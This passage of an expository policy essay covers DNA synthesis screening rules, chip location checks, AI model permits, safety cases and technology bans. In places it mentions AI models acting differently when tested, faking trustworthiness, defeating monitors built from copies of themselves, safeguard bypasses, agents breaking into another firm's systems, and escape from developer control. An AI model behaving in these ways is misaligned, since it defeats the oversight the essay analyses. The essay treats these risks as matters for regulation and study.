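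In 2009, two large suppliers proposed a cheaper system that would check orders automatically against a fixed list, with no human review. *Nature* called the resulting dispute a "standards war". Critics said the system would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and its backers had withdrawn it by September. Two months later, the same two companies helped found the IGSC, whose protocol required an expert to review matches. So voluntary standards did not simply fall to those of the cheapest firm. The US government published its own voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found pervasive compliance.

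Compliance did not guarantee that screening could stop a deceptive customer. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which researchers posed as an organisation that had no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them fragments that together would have been enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. Turning such fragments into a virus would still take considerable skill, which some biologists think is the real barrier. But screening is meant to stop even customers who have that skill, and in this test it mostly failed.

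DNA suppliers themselves now want binding rules. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, complains that a careful company pays for screening and sometimes turns away revenue, while a company that skips the checks may win the order. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and Nobel laureates in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation says it co-organised the letter in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach, according to The Decoder's report *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

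Industries rarely ask for regulation, and when one does, its reasons may be partly self-interested. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a badly designed rule could protect large suppliers from competition. Free screening software, which at least two non-profit projects offer, reduces that risk.

In 2024, the US government first made screening a condition of federal research funding, under a framework that required funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. The suppliers certified themselves. The framework combined the two kinds of standard. It fixed the length of DNA to examine, but according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers could choose their own software, with federal standards, where available, to determine whether it was good enough. The requirement was due to start in April 2025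 and become stricter in October 2026, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* sets out. In May 2025, President Trump ordered that the framework be revised or replaced within 90 days.

The replacement took until 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains its main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must run every order of 50 or more letters through a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the programs and the suppliers by trying to get past them,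 so companies no longer just vouch for themselves. A grantee that violates the policy can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The verified programs will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. At the invented error rates above, that would mean roughly 10,000 useless reports for each real one, so NIST's definition of a flagged order matters a great deal. NIST's duties also depend on available funding. Wang reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the policy as real progress but told *Science* that NIST has a lot of work to do in a short time and may not get the money.

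The policy does not cover privately funded work, which accounts for an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen them all, but the policy does not require it to.

**The Senate bill.** S. 3741 would close most of that gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. The rules would have to include:

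- screening of orders against an official list of sequences of concern, and checks that customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate purpose;
- a confidential way to compare orders across suppliers, so that somebody who splits a dangerous sequence between several companies does not escape notice;
- audits, with attempts to trick suppliers at random intervals;
- faster review for established institutions, and exemptions from customer checks for plainly harmless products.

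The Attorney General could sue a supplier that broke the rules, even if no one had been harmed. A court could order the supplier to stop or to pay up to $500,000 if it is an individual and $750,000 if it is an organisation. The draft's enforcement clause refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. The draft also covers only sales to people in the United States, so an American company could sell unscreened DNA abroad. NTI wants Congress to cover foreign customers as well.

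Senator Cotton's office lists the suppliers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced, but neither chamber had passed it by mid-November. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee after its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

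Other governments have chosen different mixtures of duty and advice.

| Measure | Who must comply | Penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Federally funded researchers, and suppliers that want their business | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
| US bill S. 3741 | All suppliers of DNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | Up to $500,000 or $750,000 | In committee |
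| UK guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None | Published October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that sell or make synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5 percent of annual worldwide revenue | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, with the details left to regulators | Offences for non-compliance | Stalled |

The British guidance is voluntary but quite detailed. For example, suppliers should ask customers to update their information every 18 months and keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. The European proposal has by far the strongest penalty for a large company, since 5 percent of revenue would exceed the American bill's maximum for any supplier with annual sales above $15 million. The proposal would also require benchtop machines to have built-in screening. New Zealand included screening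 in a much broader gene technology bill, which stalled over a dispute about genetically modified organisms. The delay to screening was probably avoidable, since screening on its own has attracted little opposition.

### Will screening go out of date?

Most screening software checks for resemblance to known dangers. AI tools can now design proteins that may do the same job as a natural one but look quite different, so these proteins could get past the software without anyone intending it.

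For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer. They ran the resulting tens of thousands of variants through four biosecurity screening programs, which could not reliably detect them. The researchers then worked with the software's developers on an update, after which the programs caught an average of about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

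The study offers encouraging evidence that developers can quickly repair a weakness once somebody has found it. It is less informative about the danger, because the researchers did not make the proteins and could only estimate which ones would have worked. An attacker can also choose what to order, so the remaining 3 percent should not be read like the random failure rate of a car part. Zakaria and colleagues note that when other researchers later tested updated software on fragments of redesigned sequences, the results varied between programs.

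Even committed supporters of DNA screening have become more cautious. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that treats screening as central to its strategy, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because scientists have become better at joining short pieces together. They also say that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated. They are still optimistic about the fixes, but accept that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped.

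Design standards tend to become outdated. A rule requiring suppliers to examine every stretch of 200 letters was reasonable in 2010 but looks lax now. The new federal threshold is 50, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already worries that someone could evade it by splitting an order across suppliers. The natural alternative is a performance standard, which prescribes the result. For example, it could require a screening program to catch a certain share of hidden test orders, with the tests changing over time. NIST's planned trials could work this way. A performance standard would let suppliers adopt better methods without waiting for a new rule, though it would still be scientifically difficult to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does.

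Regulators also have to revise their rules on time. The US government said in 2010 that it would review its guidance regularly, but it took 13 years to issue a revision. S. 3741 would require one at least every two years, which is still a long time given how quickly AI changes, and would create a faster procedure for adding newly discovered dangers to the list.

Benchtop machines need their own restriction, since nobody outside the laboratory sees what they print. Under the November policy, a new machine must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall objects that this does nothing about the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins, but does not require them to. Monrad and colleagues consider securing these machines essential to their plan,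 but as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full time.

### Unscreened suppliers and secret lists

If American suppliers screen and others do not, dangerous orders may go to the others. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and no national screening policy. Only 69 of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. That figure probably understates how much screening takes place, because it counts small and large firms equally and misses firms that screen without advertising it. The large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke, for instance, belong to the IGSC. However, researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers.

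Mehta and Hopkins reply that the United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers will adopt American standards to keep American customers. They think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This is a good argument about suppliers, but it is weaker about attackers, because a foreign company could screen only its American orders and someone planning an attack would look for such a company. The argument works only if suppliers find it simpler to run one system for everybody. Many may, especially if the software is free, but an agreement with China would be more reliable. ChinaTalk argues that screening would suit such an agreement because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and cheap for both sides.

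Partial coverage still has some value if attackers cannot tell which suppliers are careless, because an attacker who guesses wrong risks being reported to the police. Monrad and colleagues therefore want governments to avoid revealing the careless ones. This is hard to combine with certification, because researchers have to know which suppliers they may use, and a list of certified suppliers inevitably gives some idea of which ones are not certified.

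Governments face a similar problem in deciding whether to publish the list of dangerous sequences. If the list is public, suppliers can apply it consistently and scientists can correct its mistakes, but malicious readers can use it to learn which sequences are worth making. The extra danger is small for well-known pathogens, because their names are already in public regulations and many of their sequences are in public databases. It is greater for sequences whose danger is not widely known. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoids publication by encrypting both the customer's order and the database before comparing them. The supplier learns whether there is a match but cannot read the list. However, a scientist whose order matches a secret entry will find it hard to show that the entry is wrong.

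### Chips and AI models

The most powerful AI systems depend on specialised chips, which very few companies can make, fewer than can synthesise DNA. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, but smugglers can buy them legally in one country and move them to another. Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location.

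One proposed way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted computer at a known place sends the message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, and it doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A location check is much milder than a remote off switch. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has opposed such switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them.

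Developers can also restrict what a finished model will do. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. As in DNA screening, the company examines the request and decides which customers to trust with more. The company chose the restriction itself and could relax it, as was true of DNA screening before the funding rules.

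Comparing AI models with benchtop machines raises the problem of control after release. OpenAI runs Astra on computers it controls, so it can tighten the limits whenever it finds a weakness. A developer that publishes a model's files for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain them to ignore the built-in limits.

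## What should a developer have to prove to get a permit?

A published AI model and a spreading virus are both hard to recall, so a government that wants to examine either must do so before its release. A permit requirement allows this because the activity stays illegal unless the authority finds the evidence convincing.

People use "licence" for three different arrangements. Registration requires a developer to tell an authority who it is and what it is doing, but the authority cannot refuse permission. A licence for a person or facility depends on competence, so a pilot who passes the test can fly many times without seeking permission for each flight. US nuclear regulators license both power stations and the individual operators in their control rooms. Approval applies to one product or activity, such as a drug or field trial. A competent company can still make a dangerous product, so licensing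 the company is not enough when the danger varies from one product to the next.

### What a permit law has to settle

A permit law has to specify when it applies, what the applicant must show, what conditions come with approval and how long approval lasts. The examples below show how three established systems do this.

| | US medicines | US nuclear reactors | Engineered organisms in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
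| Trigger | Selling a new drug | Building or running a reactor | Releasing or selling the organism |
| Evidence | Controlled trials of effectiveness, and safety tests | Safety analysis, including modelled accidents | Environmental risk assessment |
| Conditions | Labelling, reports of side effects, sometimes more trials | Operating limits and inspections | Labelling and a monitoring plan |
| Duration | No fixed end, but the regulator can withdraw approval | 40 years, renewable for up to 20 at a time | Up to 10 years for sale, renewable |

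Whether European rules cover an organism depends on how it was made, so they would miss a dangerous plant produced by ordinary breeding. Huber (1988), a critic of the American rules, reports in *The Liability and Regulatory Threat to Biotech* that a US National Academy of Sciences panel wanted regulators to look at the nature of the organism instead. That makes more scientific sense, but a regulator can see at once which method a laboratory used, while testing how dangerous the organism is may take years.

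The applicant carries the burden of proof before approval, but afterwards the burden often moves to the regulator. In 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran another trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the FDA's attempt to withdraw approval, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. A permit that expires avoids some of this trouble because the holder has to make the case again to renew it.

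### Six hundred trials without a disaster

Suppose that releasing a new technology would be worth $50 billion to society, and that its worst outcome would cost $10 trillion. Ignoring all smaller harms, the release is worth the risk only if the chance of the worst outcome is below

$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.5 percent.

To show this by testing, the developer would need many trials without a disaster. If each trial has a chance p of disaster, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can be 95 percent confident that the true chance is below p once such a clean run would happen no more than 5 percent of the time at p. So it must solve

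(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

and for small p the answer is close to n = 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With p at 0.5 percent, the developer needs about 600 trials.

A headache pill can be tested 600 times by giving it to 600 patients, but each trial of a technology that might cause a catastrophe would have to be a full release into the world, where customers and criminals could use it. If the true chance of disaster were 0.5 percent per release, 600 trials would cause three disasters on average and cost $30 trillion.

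Laboratory tests are safer but don't give the same assurance. Six hundred similar questions to one AI model are not independent trials, because they can all miss the same flaw. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The limit also gets stricter as the potential damage grows. If the worst outcome cost $1,000 trillion, the developer would need about 60,000 clean trials.

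The limit also applies only to a single release. If 20 developers each released a product with a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5 percent. A regulator who judges each application separately could approve every one correctly and still permit more total risk than the public would accept.

### What regulators use instead

Because disasters are rare, engineers break a possible disaster down into steps they can test. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if three barriers all fail. If each barrier gets through 30 trials without failing, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is then below 0.1 percent. This takes 90 trials, while testing the whole system for the same result would take 3,000.

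The saving depends on the barriers failing independently. If a single event defeats all three one time in a hundred, the chance of catastrophe is at least 1 percent, twice the limit. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami flooded the emergency generators of several reactors. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using one model to answer requests and a copy of it to watch for dangerous answers, because a trick that works on the first may also work on the copy.

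Nuclear regulators have used this kind of modelling since the 1970s, long enough to check it roughly against experience. The American benchmark is less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's commercial reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and five cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 4,000 years of operation. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no American regulator would have licensed, and three of the five cores melted in one accident, at Fukushima. But it suggests that such models are useful and somewhat optimistic.

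A safety margin allows for errors in the risk model. Chemical regulators often take the highest dose that did animals no harm and divide it by 100, because people may be more sensitive than animals and some people more sensitive than others. An AI regulator could likewise require precautions well before a model reaches the test score that experts consider dangerous. Choosing the margin would be harder for AI, since nobody has decades of data on how test scores relate to harm, and a new model may score high enough to cross the whole margin at once.

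A safety case organizes such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with tests, calculations or procedures. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The approach suits new technologies because the regulator does not have to know in advance which tests matter.

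*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four possible arguments for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it if it is able, that it is trustworthy enough not to try even if the controls would fail, or that other AI systems that have proved credible judge it to be safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it eventually becomes false as the technology improves. OpenAI could no longer use it for cyberattacks after rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical". Trustworthiness is much harder to show, because an untrustworthy model trying to pass the test would give the same answers as a trustworthy one.

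A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. So a safety case offers little protection unless its readers have the expertise to find the weak claims and the power to reject it.

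### What permits did for medicines

In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. Under the law at the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, kept objecting that the safety data were inadequate. Late in 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

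Congress responded in 1962 by ending automatic approval and requiring proof that a drug is effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement did not address the thalidomide problem very directly, since Kelsey had already used the old safety rule to keep the drug off the market.

The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), tried to measure the law's effect on patients. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He estimated that without the law, new drugs would have kept appearing at roughly the old rate, and that the law did patients as much net harm as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

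Critics found two weaknesses in Peltzman's estimate. First, drug discovery was slowing in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser, and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Regulation was therefore responsible for a good part of the American decline, but not all of it. Second, Peltzman had inferred the value of new drugs from what people bought, which works only if doctors and patients can recognise a useless drug. Apparently they often could not, since by 1984 an official review of medicines that had gone on sale before the 1962 law had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective.

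The 1962 rules therefore probably delayed some good drugs or kept them off the market, though fewer than Peltzman thought. Nobody knows how many disasters like thalidomide the rules prevented, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

A regulator can reduce the harm from delay by requiring less evidence when waiting is deadly. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a good one. They calculated that the best threshold was between about 24 and 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The same method would set a very strict standard for a potentially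 catastrophic technology, because a wrong approval could do so much harm, but a developer could still argue that delay would also lead to deaths.

### Did licensing make nuclear power expensive?

For decades, an American company needed one permit to build a nuclear reactor and another to run it, so it could spend a fortune on a plant before learning whether the plant could open. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation, because state and county authorities refused to take part in its evacuation plan. In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence that settles most licensing questions before construction.

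Reactors remained expensive to build under the combined licence. Two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licences in 2012, began operating in 2023 and 2024, and cost around $35 billion in total, more than twice the original budget.

Researchers disagree about how much regulation raised the cost of nuclear plants. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even after adjusting for inflation. Builders had to tear out and redo finished work whenever a requirement changed. Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the costs into components in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) and found a smaller role for regulation. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than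 doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

The two accounts are closer than they look, because rule changes during construction also leave workers idle and require extra supervision. The later study is more persuasive about the size of the effect because it traces costs item by item. Cohen's evidence supports settling the requirements before work begins more than it supports lowering them.

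Recent reforms aim mainly to speed up nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered fees for some applicants and required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Reactors take years to build, so it is too early to know whether any of this cuts costs. A deadline is useful when the regulator is slow, but if the evidence is still incomplete when the deadline arrives, the regulator must either refuse the permit or accept weaker proof. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, avoided that choice only by repeatedly restarting a 60-day clock.

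### Engineered organisms

Anyone who wants to sell a living engineered organism in the European Union must submit an environmental risk assessment, and consent lasts for at most ten years. The political decision, which comes after the scientific one, has often been the slow part. The developers of Amflora, a potato with starch for industrial use, applied in 1996, and the European Commission approved it in 2010. Its owner, BASF, gave up on the European market in 2012, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not followed the proper procedure. Only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize, grows commercially in the EU. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of these rules.

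American developers had a different complaint in the 1980s. Huber describes a system in which any of several agencies could refuse permission, so no single approval was final. Two agencies argued for more than a year over which should regulate a cattle drug made by Genentech. Another company injected an altered bacterium into trees on its roof, apparently in line with one agency's guidelines, and a second agency fined it for an unauthorised release. Researchers took at least two engineered vaccines to Argentina and New Zealand for testing.

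Huber wanted a single agency to give firms a prompt and final answer. His examples support using a single agency, but finality is riskier for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A regulator needs to be able to revise its approval of an organism or an AI model when somebody discovers a new danger. The examples also show how strict permit rules in one country can move the risk to another without reducing it, which is why Wilson wanted a treaty.

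### Proposals to license AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. That September, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, argued for tiered global rules that would spare minor uses of AI needless intrusion. None of these proposals became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers only to report their largest training runs, and President Trump rescinded it in 2025.

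The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, sets out a more detailed scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (matching human experts at what they do best). He also sets a limit on computation, counted in basic arithmetic operations.

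| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on use; possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, with an off switch that nobody can remove |
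| 4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement raises the limit |

The scheme requires registration where the danger is moderate and approval where it is high, both before training and before release. The check before training matters because a dangerous model could escape or be stolen while still in the laboratory. But the agents of late 2026 would probably belong in tier 3, and no developer has yet shown that it can write the guarantee required for that tier. The scheme might therefore stop much of today's frontier development until a developer shows that it can.

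One objection to licensing is that it protects large companies from competition. If a safety case cost $20 million, a company that spends $1 billion a year on research could easily pay for it, while a start-up with $30 million could not afford it. Lawmakers can exempt small firms. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft law from the AI company Anthropic that builds on a framework covering only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Exempting small firms largely answers the objection, but it leaves out any small company that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous.

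Computation is a rather arbitrary trigger as well. Aguirre concedes that it is a very imperfect proxy for capability, and he cites a study of image recognition which found that the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about a hundredth of that in five years, and a fixed limit would no longer stop it. Some American lawmakers would therefore let the regulator change the limit. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes their bill's "adaptable and rolling threshold". A regulator could also use computation only to choose which models to examine, and then grant or refuse permits based on what those models can do.

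The most serious difficulty is the lack of an agreed safety test. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that risk rules built for older AI do not suit large language models, and that governments should regulate particular applications instead. That works well for a model that reads X-rays, since a medical regulator knows what a good reading looks like. It does not help much with a model that escapes its developer's control or helps anyone who asks to carry out a cyberattack, because nobody submits either of these for approval as an application.

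A supporter of licensing can reply that a developer who cannot show that a possible catastrophe is unlikely should not release the product. This reply is sound but incomplete, because a regulator without a test may refuse every application or approve any that comes with enough paperwork. A workable law would have to state the acceptable level of risk and let developers choose how to show that they meet it.

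### A permit without a permit law

The US government restricted two AI models in June 2026 without any such standard. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber abilities before other trusted partners get them. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises mandatory licensing.

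Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a researcher at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the models, and the company switched both off for all customers. Anthropic objected that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

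In return, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its work on security risks and to report malicious use, and the department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Like a permit holder, the company had to meet conditions and could lose its permission, but nobody had told it beforehand what its safeguards had to withstand. The legal basis was also doubtful. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export law traditionally covers things that cross a border, while these models stay on servers in the United States and only access to them crosses the border.

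The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. In late July, it was still unclear whether the review was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

### Who can stop a model in December 2026?

The European Commission has the clearest power. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training, and must assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. It can also order a recall. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*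 that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

The Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The NRC, by comparison, employed roughly 2,800 people in 2024. A unit of 36 can examine a few models closely, but it would struggle to review a detailed safety case for every major release.

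The EU's AI Act sets conditions that "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, must meet before sale, though in many cases the provider itself assesses whether they do. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026).

China comes closest to requiring prior approval. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file it with the authorities, who can in practice delay a launch. The assessment mainly covers the content the service generates. A 2024 technical standard required at least 90 percent of a sample of answers to be acceptable. That threshold may be reasonable for offensive content, but it would be useless for an outcome that must happen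 less than 0.5 percent of the time.

The United States has no general law that requires a permit for an AI model. State laws demand published safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, annual audits, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Several proposals in Congress would go further:

- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government permission both to develop and to release advanced models, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains. It remains in committee.
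- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident, but not one that occurs during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
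- Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts explains that the danger would have to be foreseeable and close at hand, and big enough to do over $1 billion of damage or to kill or badly injure over 50 people. It would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The Sanders bill and the Anthropic draft put the burden of proof on opposite sides. If nobody could establish whether a model had a 0.1 percent or a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, a developer required to prove safety would not get a permit, while a government required to prove danger would probably not get its court order. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law.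 Democrats will control Congress from January and want stricter rules, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

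## When is a total ban justified, and do bans hold?

A regulator with no workable safety test may end up refusing every permit application. If it expects to, banning the activity outright is more honest and avoids paperwork. But a ban also stops the rare project that deserves approval, so it needs a stronger justification than a permit requirement.

### What a ban can forbid

A ban can cover research on a technology, its possession, sale or release, or only one use of it. It can be permanent or a moratorium that ends when a stated condition is met. It can rest on a treaty, a national statute, a condition of research funding, or just an agreement among scientists.

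| Ban | What it forbids | How long | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Until scientists had assessed the hazards | Scientists' agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Making and possessing biological weapons | No end date | Treaty |
| Montreal Protocol | Producing and consuming listed chemicals | Permanent, reached in stages | Treaty and national laws |
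| Bans on heritable genome editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Mostly permanent | Statutes and guidelines |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Some research on three kinds of virus | Until a new review policy | Funding condition |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Particular uses of AI | No end date | Statute |

### Why ban anything outright?

Supporters of bans usually start from the fact that some losses are permanent. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this can justify waiting even when a project looks worthwhile on current evidence. Suppose a technology would bring $150 billion of benefits but has a 1 percent chance of being a kind that causes a $10 trillion disaster. Releasing it now is worth, on average,

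$150 billion − $100 billion = $50 billion,

so a simple cost-benefit test approves it. Now suppose that a five-year moratorium would cost $20 billion in delayed benefits, and that research in those five years would reveal whether the technology is the dangerous kind. Society would then release it only if it was safe, and the expected value rises to

0.99 × $130 billion = $128.7 billion.

If the research reveals nothing, waiting loses $20 billion. The moratorium is worthwhile on these figures if the research has slightly more than a one-in-five chance of settling the question. A moratorium is therefore hard to defend when nobody is doing the research that could end it.

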